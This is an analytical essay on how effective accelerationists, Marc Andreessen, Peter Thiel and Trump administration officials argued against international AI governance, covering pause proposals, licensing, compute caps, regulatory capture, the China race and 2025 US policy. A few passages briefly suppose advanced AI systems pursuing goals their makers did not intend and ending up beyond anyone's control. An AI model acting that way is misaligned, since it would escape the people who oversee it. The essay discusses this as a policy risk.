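# Accelerationists and the Tech Right Against Global AI Governance

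## Effective accelerationism and the proposals it opposed, 2022–2023

Global AI governance means any arrangement between states to steer artificial intelligence, from non-binding summit declarations to treaties with enforceable limits. It became a political issue in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some people in the technology industry opposed it almost immediately. An online movement called effective accelerationism (e/acc) argued that technology, above all AI, and the economy should grow faster and without central control. Venture investors adopted parts of this argument, and some people from their circle later made AI policy in Donald Trump's second administration. They all believe that international control of AI is more dangerous than most of what it would prevent.

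### The range of proposals

The mildest proposals were for governments to discuss and study the risks of AI. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm and that states should examine the risks together. The United States and China both signed the declaration, which created no duties. Proposals for shared standards were somewhat stronger. Two days before the summit, the G7 governments issued a voluntary code of conduct that asked developers to test models before release and report serious incidents.

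Other proposals would have let governments or an international body stop AI projects. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, called on AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Over a thousand people initially signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, as Nadia Asparouhova recounts in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024). In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Under such an approval regime, nobody may build or release these models without a public authority's permission. Later that month Altman and two colleagues suggested that superintelligence would need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors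 check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. This international body would inspect and restrict any project above a set threshold of capability or compute (the chips and processing power behind a model). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, went furthest, calling in *Time* in March for a worldwide limit on the compute used in any training run, and for states to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it.

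The Biden administration favoured mostly mild forms of international cooperation on AI, and never asked for an international licensing body or a treaty on compute. Its executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and told federal departments to seek common frameworks with other countries. Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which passed without a vote, and that September it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, a binding treaty. The administration's cooperation had limits, since it also cut China off from advanced chips. US policy turned away from this cooperative approach in 2025.

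### Life, markets and free energy

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is older than most of the proposals it opposed, and it began as a reaction against pessimism and timidity about technology. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum machine learning at Google, spent late nights during the pandemic in audio discussions on Twitter with other engineers who found their employers timid and the public gloomy about technology. In May 2022 he announced the movement under the pseudonym "Beff Jezos", in what he later conceded was partly a joke. The movement's name mocks effective altruism, which tries to do the most good by calculation and had become a main source of money for AI safety research. The term "accelerationism" comes from an earlier school of thought around the British philosopher Nick Land.

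On 10 July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord, the second being a co-founder who is still anonymous, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of point-form claims that runs from physics to economic policy. It begins with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter under a steady flow of energy tends to settle into forms that absorb and dissipate that energy well. The mathematics behind it compares the probability of a process with that of the same process run backwards:

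P(path) / P(reversed path) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore exponentially unlikely to undo itself. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. Their conclusion goes beyond the equation, which compares the probability of a path with that of its own reverse. England's comparison of two different outcomes has further terms, including how easily the matter can reach each one.

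The pair then argue that living things replicate because more copies burn more free energy, which makes evolution a special case of the principle. They describe intelligence as the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since it finds patterns that lead to resources. People form competing firms and states, which the pair call meta-organisms. In their account, a market moves resources towards the meta-organisms that are useful to civilisation as a whole, so capitalism is "a form of intelligence".

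Jezos and bayeslord base their case against central control on variance, citing the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. They argue that regulators suppress variance because uniform things are easier to govern, and that a society that lets them will adapt more slowly. They also argue that regulators cannot know enough, because they work from crude models of a chaotic system, and that even complete surveillance would not help, because regulators would still have to reduce what they saw to terms a human can follow. They add that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy and that corruption at the top spreads to everything below.

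Much of this restates Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument about dispersed knowledge in engineering terms, and it applies to the same cases. It is a strong argument against a planner who wants to choose which technologies succeed, but a much weaker one against a rule that needs little knowledge to apply, such as a duty to report tests or a ceiling on the size of a training run. The point about corruption at the top does apply to a world authority, perhaps better than to anything else. Fisher's theorem applies poorly, because selection improves a population by letting the less fit members die out. That is bearable when the members are start-ups, but selection cannot work when the failure is a global catastrophe, because there is only one civilisation.

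The document ends by advising readers to leave new technologies to the free market, speed up the process, and follow the "will of the universe". It also disclaims any particular allegiance to biological life, arguing that intelligence will have to move to other materials to reach the stars.

### From "is" to "ought"

Even if all the physics were right, it would show only what tends to happen, not whether people should want it. Concluding that they should is what philosophers since David Hume have called deriving an "ought" from an "is". A reader made this objection in a comment under the *Notes*, using the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients will feed newer living things.

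Verdon replies at several points in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, a nearly three-hour interview from December 2023. He compares thermodynamics to gravity, which exists whether anyone likes it or not, and says that e/acc only points this out. But a process as inevitable as gravity would not need a movement to support it. If regulators can slow the process, as e/acc fears, then people have a choice about it and physics alone does not determine the outcome. Verdon partly concedes this when he says that the tendency is statistical and that civilisation's course is not fixed.

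Elsewhere he supplies the missing premise. The adaptive process "is good and we should keep it going", he told Fridman, and he called that the core thesis. This is a respectable move, though it makes e/acc a moral view like its rivals. He defends it by comparison with effective altruism, which he says tries to maximise pleasant feeling and so could end up approving of people who sit drugged by their screens. Energy use, he argues, is objective and hard to game. It is measurable, but that does not show it measures anything worth having. The original text changes terms on this point. In its opening claims life turns free energy into entropy, but by the end civilisation is turning it into "utility", a word that has no definition in thermodynamics and is the source of all the value in the argument.

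Verdon also appeals to the people who could live if civilisation grows, and to the value of consciousness. Those are ordinary moral reasons, and probably the ones that persuade his followers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, a hostile but detailed account of Verdon's debate with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, reports in a footnote that Verdon briefly admitted he also values things other than energy and growth for their own sake.

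Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, also sees AI development as an evolutionary process, but he argues that it will favour AIs over humans. When Fridman raised this argument, Verdon answered that markets keep only the AIs that people find useful, much as people bred wolves into dogs. This answer depends on people continuing to do the selecting, which Hendrycks doubts.

### Against concentrated control

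Verdon's second argument does not rely on his physics. He argues that advanced AI lets whoever holds it predict and steer other people's behaviour, so if only a government and a few companies close to it have such systems, everyone else loses the means to resist. He told Fridman that he feared a "government backed AI cartel" and wanted "separation of AI and state". In his view the danger does not depend on the leaders being bad people, because a central structure attracts those who would like to capture it. His example was OpenAI, where a few board members had dismissed Altman the month before and nearly brought the company down. His remedy borrows from quantum computing, in which engineers spread information over many components so that no single fault can destroy it. He argues that there should likewise be many AI developers, with freely available models never far behind the best private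 ones.

In December 2024, the libertarian magazine Reason published an interview, *Guillaume Verdon*, under the question of whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI". Verdon explained the analogy in The Atlas Society's *Objectively Speaking with Gill Verdon Transcript* (2025). He said that private weapons deny the state an absolute monopoly on violence, and that an AI a person owns and controls would protect that person against manipulation by institutions with their own AI.

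Verdon's argument rules out less governance than the rhetoric suggests. Fridman read him four recommendations from a paper by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. Verdon objected to the demand that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which he found arbitrary. He expected independent auditors to appear anyway, because customers would want them, and he had already said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. His argument does not apply to a declaration like Bletchley's or a scientific panel, because neither gives anyone a monopoly. It does apply to licences and compute limits, which would let permit holders build what others may not. He adds that such safety measures have no natural stopping point, because one can always ask for more certainty, and that the demands end in complete surveillance.

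He overstated how close the United States had come to this. He told Fridman that Biden's executive order would put open-source language models under government control and make people register their graphics chips, and in 2025 he still said it would have killed open-source AI. The order's reporting requirements applied to training runs larger than any publicly known at the time and to the owners of very large computing clusters. The order commissioned a study of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Commerce Department's report of July 2024 recommended monitoring these models but not restricting them.

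A harder problem is that power over AI can concentrate without regulation. When Fridman suggested that one company might pull ahead and keep its methods secret, Verdon replied that he did not expect a sudden leap and that rivals kept appearing, such as Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral. Yet he also named the chip designer Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the machine-maker ASML as points where one actor could seize control of the whole supply chain. Markets produced that arrangement, and his answer to it is a new kind of chip, which his company, Extropic, is developing. He therefore has a commercial interest in dispersed computing, just as the large developers may have one in rules that suit them.

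The Second Amendment analogy also has a gap. Equal tools protect people when attack and defence use the same tool. This is plausible for propaganda, since a personal AI might spot a fake made by another AI. It is much less plausible for an engineered virus, because the victim needs a vaccine and has little use for an equally capable model. In late 2023, Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed d/acc, a variant of e/acc that would speed up defensive technologies in particular. Verdon called it a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety. The two men were still arguing over concentrated power and open source in April 2026 on *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a podcast from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

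Verdon said little about relations between states. Fridman observed that nations answer to no higher authority and asked whether there would always be competition at the very top. Verdon agreed, and compared this competition to a company letting two teams work on similar technology and then closing the weaker one.

### Who belongs to the tech right

The tech right is a looser category of technology investors, founders and officials aligned with the Trump administration who want fast AI development and light regulation. E/acc contributes to it but is not the same thing. An informal Twitter poll cited by Asparouhova found e/acc's followers split about evenly between left and right, and Verdon described the movement to Fridman as "up versus down". By February 2024, according to AlphaGrowth's rough transcript, *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), he was calling it more libertarian and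 opposed to both effective altruists and the neoreactionaries, a right-wing movement that would replace liberal democracy with something like monarchy.

Investors began associating themselves with effective accelerationism in 2023. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their profiles by September, according to The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023). Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, hosted Verdon on his podcast in an episode titled "Accelerate or Die!" (Lonsdale, *Ep 76*). A profile tag or a podcast invitation is weak evidence that these investors believed in a thermodynamic destiny. They could want open competition and few rules simply because they own shares in young companies.

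The officials came largely from the same professional world. David Sacks, whom Trump picked as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was a venture investor. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen's firm. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had worked for the investor Peter Thiel and then for the AI data company Scale AI. Verdon says Biden's approach to AI was the main reason he moved towards the Trump administration.

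Musk fits none of these groups neatly. He signed the pause letter, founded an AI company the same year, and later became Trump's most prominent ally in the industry. Verdon, who admires Musk, admitted to Fridman that Musk's support for AI regulation was somewhat contradictory.

Effective accelerationism differs most sharply from the position of officials on national advantage. Its theory concerns the growth of civilisation as a whole and gives no reason to prefer an American AI industry to a Chinese one. Verdon does prefer an American one. He told Fridman that slowing down would serve America's adversaries, and he told The Atlas Society that he regretted Google's retreat from military work. Officials pursue national advantage as part of their job, and they use the powers of the state, which Verdon wanted to keep separate from AI.

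## The arguments of 2023: regulatory capture, world government and China

Marc Andreessen had combined an appeal to national advantage with the libertarian case against AI regulation well before his allies held office. He published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that June because, as he told the technology writer Ben Thompson, a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (reported in Fortune by Shin, 2023). In October he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which is closer to a creed and lists the two founders of effective accelerationism among its "patron saints". Andreessen now sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS.

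The manifesto never discusses an AI treaty. Its closest targets appear in a section on "enemies", by which Andreessen means ideas, not people. They include regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they regulate, and the Precautionary Principle, which holds that governments may act against a possible harm before they have proof of it. He lists "existential risk" and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which member states adopted in 2015, among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. His closest reference to world government is one phrase in a long list, the "Universal and Homogeneous State" of Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born French philosopher who thought history was heading towards a single state of equal citizens.

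Andreessen also writes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that deaths a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". He counts the patients who die waiting for a cure but leaves out anyone a hasty release might kill, so the argument will persuade only readers who already think the danger is small. His arguments about international control are mostly in the June essay.

### Regulatory capture

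Andreessen takes his main argument from Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle, an economist, went to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected industry to oppose the costly ones, but found that some companies were afraid he would get rid of them. He explained this by comparing it to the laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because the laws close their legal competitors for a day.

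Andreessen moves the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers to national Prohibition in the 1920s. His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", a charge made again in 2026. He names no one in this passage, but Sam Altman had asked the Senate for an AI licensing agency three weeks earlier. Andreessen writes that the bootleggers win and that the Baptists end up as their cover, even when the Baptists are right.

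That is a stronger claim than Yandle's. Yandle explains why rules with both kinds of support get passed and last, but does not say they must fail. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued that regulators have to balance several interests and so serve at least part of the public interest.

Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He says that reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", that the banks co-opted the law, and that they are now much larger. The biggest banks did grow. JPMorgan Chase's assets rose from about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2008 to about $3.7 trillion at the end of 2022, though nominal US GDP grew slightly faster. Some of the largest jumps came from mergers during the crisis, before the law existed. Dodd-Frank also put its heaviest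 requirements on banks with more than $50 billion in assets, and large banks fought many of them. The law failed to shrink the banks, but that does not show that they got the law they wanted.

Regulation can, however, help large companies by driving out smaller competitors, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a rule obliges every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on testers, auditors and lawyers. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 50 per cent for a start-up with sales of $40 million, which would probably close. If such closures raise the large company's sales by 1 per cent, or $100 million, and it keeps half of that as profit, it gains $50 million for the $20 million it spends, and so has a financial incentive to lobby for the rule. A treaty would increase the effect because it would also cover foreign competitors, which a national rule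 does not.

All this assumes that the rule applies to everybody. A rule that applies only above some high level of spending or compute costs small start-ups nothing, and in May 2023 OpenAI asked governments to exempt projects below a significant threshold from licences and audits. Such an exemption does not help a start-up that wants to build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and incumbents have most reason to fear that kind of start-up. But $20 million is little compared with the cost of training such a model. An approval regime is more worrying, because an official can delay or refuse a newcomer however much it is willing to spend.

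Yandle advises reading the details of a rule to spot capture. Bootleggers, for example, want a ban on Sunday sales but would never support a ban on Sunday drinking. He looks for rules that are stricter for newcomers than for existing firms. A 1977 clean-air law, welcomed by producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, required costly scrubbers in every new coal-fired power station, even those that burned clean coal. A licence for new AI models that exempted those already on sale would fit this pattern. The pause letter of March 2023 does not, because it asked for a pause only on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and OpenAI's rivals could have spent the six months catching up.

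The lobbying record is mixed too. In 2022 OpenAI urged European officials not to class general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Self-interested companies would oppose a rule that burdened them and spared small competitors. Andreessen's firm also opposed the bill, arguing that start-ups would suffer if developers became wary of releasing open models.

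Andreessen says that anyone who is paid a salary or grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger. By that standard he is one too. He ends the essay by saying that he and his firm are thrilled to back AI builders, and in December 2023 the firm led a large investment in Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. His investments give him a reason to dislike regulation, just as OpenAI had a reason to like some kinds of it. Neither motive determines whether a given rule is good, and Andreessen says that both sides' arguments deserve a hearing on their merits.

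### DuPont and the ozone treaty

A rule may work even if an incumbent profits from it. The best evidence is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer of those chemicals, supported the treaty, and *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reconstructs its reasons.

In the mid-1970s DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which went into refrigerators, aerosols and foams. Chemists suggested in 1974 that CFCs were harming the ozone layer, and DuPont resisted regulation for about a decade. Meanwhile the business became less profitable. Americans gave up CFC aerosols, factories had spare capacity, and prices stayed flat in real terms. DuPont's scientists had identified some substitutes, but customers would not pay for them while they could still buy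 CFCs.

British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and the next year DuPont came out in favour of an international limit. The industry expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. Only governments could create a market at that price, by taking the cheaper CFCs off the market, and few other companies had the skill to compete in it. Small producers lost out, especially in developing countries. When those countries asked for compulsory licensing of the new technology, the other parties refused. Maxwell and Briscoe call this an alliance of "the green and the greedy", which is the same idea as Yandle's model.

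The treaty worked anyway. It has ended more than 99 per cent of the production and use of the substances it controls, according to the WMO, the UN's weather agency. NOAA (2026), its American counterpart, reported in November that unusual weather had made this year's ozone hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but that the ozone layer should still recover later this century. DuPont did not get everything it had hoped for. Congress taxed the windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning before DuPont had anything to sell them.

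An AI treaty would be harder to check than the Montreal Protocol. Scientists can measure chlorine in the stratosphere, so nobody had to take DuPont's word that the limits were working. No instrument can show whether a licensed AI model is safe. A licence also lets its holder go on making what others may not, whereas the protocol took the dangerous product away from every producer, including DuPont. Andreessen's warning about capture is therefore a much better argument against licences than against a ceiling that binds all developers.

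### World government

Andreessen brings up world government when discussing the use of AI by criminals, terrorists and hostile states, which he agrees is a real risk. Some people would ban AI to prevent this. He answers that plutonium is hard to obtain, whereas AI consists of mathematics and code that anyone can learn from free courses. He argues that stopping it would require "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers", which would leave no society to protect. He would rather enforce existing criminal law and use AI to defend against hackers and engineered diseases.

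Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, has a more elaborate version of this fear. He developed part of it in reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or mixed in their effects, but one might be black, meaning a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it unless that civilisation is unusually well protected. Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from household materials. He argues that safety in such a world would require very thorough policing within states and effective governance between them. His claim is conditional, and he admits that a tyrant could use such powers.

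In a 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford, the host read out Bostrom's line about "effective global governance". According to The Singju Post's transcript, Thiel responded by pointing to a "plot hole" in two old novels about the Antichrist, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, which never properly explain why the world would hand itself over to him. Thiel thinks it would do so out of fear. Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, quotes him telling the New York Times that the Antichrist would take over by talking about Armageddon "nonstop", because one-world governance is the "default political solution" to every existential risk.

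Thiel returned to the subject in the autumn of 2025, in four lectures at San Francisco's Commonwealth Club. According to Arc, someone secretly recorded the lectures and passed the recordings to journalists. The Nerd Reich, a publication hostile to Thiel, says that three major news organisations confirmed the transcripts. According to Reason (2025), Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He counted Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg among the Antichrist's "legionnaires" because, in his view, they want a world government to stop all science.

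This misdescribes the first two. Bostrom's paper rejects a general halt to technology, and Yudkowsky wants to stop one technology in particular. But part of the argument is serious and does not need the theology. People can flee a bad state, and other states can resist or outlast it. None of this would be possible with a bad world state, so its mistakes might be permanent, and anyone who worries about irreversible catastrophes should count it as one. Thiel is an awkward person to make this argument because, as the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him, Palantir's surveillance technology is the kind of thing an Antichrist could use.

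The best reply to both investors is that a limit on frontier AI would not involve most computers. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, the level at which Biden's executive order required developers to report. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, manages roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, which gives:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

That is about 32,000 chips running for three months. Even if the code is as easy to get as Andreessen says, the chips are hard to get. Each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them, and a site that holds 32,000 uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. Inspectors could register the chips at the factory and visit the few sites that have that many, and they would have no reason to look at anyone's laptop. The International Atomic Energy Agency already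 has inspection agreements with more than 180 states without governing any of them.

Unfortunately for this reply, the number of chips falls over time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that continued, the number of chips needed after t months would be:

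N(t) = 32,000 × 2^(−t/8)

After four years the same result would take 500 chips, and after six years and eight months about 30, even if the chips never improved. A fixed ceiling would by then no longer prevent that result. Governments could keep lowering the ceiling, but they would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and the system would slowly come to look like the one Andreessen describes. Published weights are even harder to control, because copying them takes hardly any compute.

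A compute limit can delay dangerous AI, perhaps by several years, but probably cannot prevent it for good. The delay's value depends on how people use it, and one good use would be building the defences that Andreessen recommends. His argument works against a permanent ban, but he never considers a temporary limit. Neither his argument nor Verdon's argument about monopoly applies to a scientific panel.

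### The race with China

Andreessen writes that the greatest risk of AI is that China, rather than the United States and its allies, achieves global dominance in it. He says that the Chinese Communist Party views AI as a tool for controlling its population, "full stop", and intends to spread that use abroad through telecoms networks, development loans and apps such as TikTok. He proposes the strategy he attributes to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War: "We win, they lose." He wants companies, scientists and governments to work together to make American and Western AI dominant everywhere, "including ultimately inside China itself". His optimism evidently has conditions, since Fortune (2023) reported him the following month discussing AI as a route either to a paradise without labour or to an authoritarian nightmare.

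"Full stop" goes too far, because the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, to which he links, covers industry, medicine and defence as well as surveillance. Still, it is a good argument against one-sided restraint. If American labs alone had followed the pause letter, Chinese developers would have had six months to catch up, and the world would have been little safer.

The argument is weaker against a limit that both countries accept and each can verify. Reagan himself made such agreements. In December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. His administration had signed the Montreal Protocol three months earlier.

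How reliable the inspections must be depends on what a cheat stands to gain. Let G be a state's gain if it breaks the agreement undetected, and L its loss if the other side finds out and abandons the agreement, both compared with keeping it. If p is the chance of detection, keeping the agreement pays when:

pL > (1 − p)G, which means p > G / (G + L)

When the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors must catch more than half of all violations. When the gain is nineteen times the loss, they must catch more than 95 per cent. Andreessen thinks that a lead in AI would decide the future of the world, which makes the gain enormous and almost any treaty unsafe. Someone who expects the country that is behind to catch up within a year can accept much less reliable inspections. American officials later also objected that China steers the international bodies that would write the rules.

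The size of L matters just as much, and it grows if a renewed race could end in an AI system that nobody controls. Andreessen leaves this out because he has already dismissed it, arguing that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. But a chess program is not alive either, and it pursues checkmate well enough to beat any human player. Whether more general systems will pursue things their makers did not intend is an engineering question, which the comparison with a toaster does not settle. If they might, having an American company build them first would not remove the danger.

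Andreessen's wish for the United States to win is also in tension with his call for "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". Anyone can download an open-weight model, including the Chinese military, so a lead in such models lasts only until their release. In 2023 the best-known open-weight models were American, above all Meta's Llama, and the usual worry was that they would help China. By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese.

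In a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, Andreessen argues that open source is good for national security. There is a reasonable case for this. If American companies keep their best models closed, programmers around the world who want a free one will build on a Chinese one and inherit whatever political censorship its makers trained into it. That is a reason for American companies to release models, but not to exempt every release from rules, however dangerous the model. Releasing models openly also fits poorly with the goal of absolute dominance, because everyone else is free to copy them.

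Chinese open-weight models also limit what American regulation can do alone, since no American law can recall a model that people everywhere have already downloaded. Andreessen could fairly take this as an argument for deregulation at home, but it is at least as good an argument for bringing China into an agreement. Without one, other countries' defences would be the only protection against people who might misuse a dangerous Chinese release.

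## How the arguments entered US policy, 2024–2025

### Little Tech and the 2024 election

In July 2024, Andreessen turned his complaint about regulatory capture into a political programme. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, he and Ben Horowitz, the co-founder of his firm, call start-ups "Little Tech" and set them against the established companies of "Big Tech" (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They write that successful companies seek rules that newcomers cannot meet, "to pull the rope ladder up behind them". They promise to support politicians who back start-ups and oppose those who are against start-ups, regardless of party or other views, and to work with those in between.

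*The Little Tech Agenda* complains mostly about American agencies. It accuses regulators of using investigations and threats against blockchain companies, of starting to do the same to AI, and of pressing banks to drop start-ups the regulators disliked. It also argues that American military and economic strength depends on technology, and that start-ups have always led American technology. By this reasoning, a rule that hurts start-ups endangers the nation, which connects Andreessen's argument about regulatory capture to his argument about China.

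Andreessen Horowitz called its platform the "Little Tech Agenda", although the firm managed more than $40 billion. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argues that the firm wants weaker protection against fraud because enforcement could hurt its investments. Matt Perault, who works on AI policy for the firm, made a better case for the agenda on a Lawfare podcast, saying that small companies bear compliance costs differently from large ones. The firm also worked with Big Tech, and by November 2024 it had issued a joint statement on AI policy with the heads of Microsoft. *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) presented the statement as a search for common ground.

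Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump on their podcast eleven days after publishing the agenda (Fortune, *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, 2024). AI was only one of their reasons. DL News' *A16z founders tout Trump's crypto cred in endorsement* stresses cryptocurrency, in which their firm had invested heavily. Both men also opposed a Democratic proposal to tax unrealised capital gains.

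Andreessen gave a more dramatic reason in December 2024, when he told the journalist Bari Weiss that Biden officials had advised him and Horowitz that spring not to fund AI start-ups. He said the officials wanted two or three large companies to build AI under close government control, which would be the cartel he had predicted in 2023. When he objected that the mathematics was already public, by his account, they replied that the state had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same again.

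Critics dispute the story, and it is hard to check because Andreessen did not name the officials. Biden's published policy was quite different, and his 2023 order told agencies to promote competition in AI and help small developers. Andreessen's firm joined a $6 billion investment in Musk's xAI in May 2024. The story therefore explains Andreessen's alarm better than it describes government policy. Perhaps an official predicted that only a few companies could afford frontier models, a common forecast at the time, and Andreessen took this as a threat. Or perhaps some officials did want more control than the policy gave them.

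### The new officials

Trump named Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios to White House posts in December 2024. Sacks had co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures and had held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home that June. He took the White House job part-time and stayed at Craft. He sold some of his holdings, and the White House gave him ethics waivers for interests he kept. Krishnan had run Andreessen Horowitz's London office. Kratsios had been chief of staff at Thiel's investment company before he joined the first Trump administration, where he became chief technology officer.

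Kratsios still saw a use for voluntary international cooperation after working for Thiel, which suggests that these ties do not explain everything. In 2019 he welcomed the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. A year later he supported American entry into the Global Partnership on AI, a body started by France and Canada, arguing that democracies needed an alternative to China's use of the technology.

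JD Vance, the new vice president, also had close ties to investors. Thiel had given $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign, and Andreessen had invested in his venture fund. At a Senate hearing on 11 July 2024, Vance complained that the chief executives who warned most loudly about AI often ran companies that already had an advantage in it. The hearing took place six days after the Little Tech Agenda came out and four days before Trump chose Vance as his running mate.

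### Repeal, and Vance in Paris

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, ending the duty to report safety tests. Three days later he signed a replacement that called for American dominance in AI and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan. He had promised the repeal at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, and the Republican platform had repeated the promise.

In February Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often companies that already led the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the people or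 the incumbent.

This is more careful than Andreessen's version. Vance says that politicians should check who gains, which is roughly Yandle's advice, but not that the bootleggers always win. He did not apply the test to any particular AI rule, however, and it gives different results for his two main foreign targets, both European laws. He said that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, burdens small firms with endless compliance costs, which is a fair example of the problem. But the Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. When he warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American companies with an international presence, he was largely defending incumbents.

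Vance left room for some international rules. He called for "international regulatory regimes" that would help AI develop rather than strangle it. He also said that not all concerns about safety should "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, reads the speech in *Emergency blog post* as perhaps accepting safety regulation if it were very light.

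The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which more than 60 nations including China supported, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). The non-binding declaration called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical and safe. It also asked governments to avoid market concentration, a concern Vance shared. A government could refuse to sign without sharing any of the tech right's views. Britain also declined, as GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) notes. Its Labour government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

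Some of Vance's supporters wanted him to go further. *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*, published the next day in From the New World, argues that Biden had subjected American companies to "global AI governance" by working with European and British regulators. It predicts that Trump will leave or renegotiate AI treaties, and says every foreign partnership must bring European "obedience to American standards". But Biden's order gave foreign regulators no authority over American companies. European law applies to those companies when they do business in Europe, regardless of what agreements the US signs.

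### The Action Plan and Chinese influence

In July, the White House published the plan Trump had ordered, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), signed by Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and national security adviser. The plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" and quotes Vance's line about incumbents to explain the repeal of Biden's order. It encourages companies to release open-weight models, partly because start-ups can use them without depending on a larger company, but leaves the decision to each developer.

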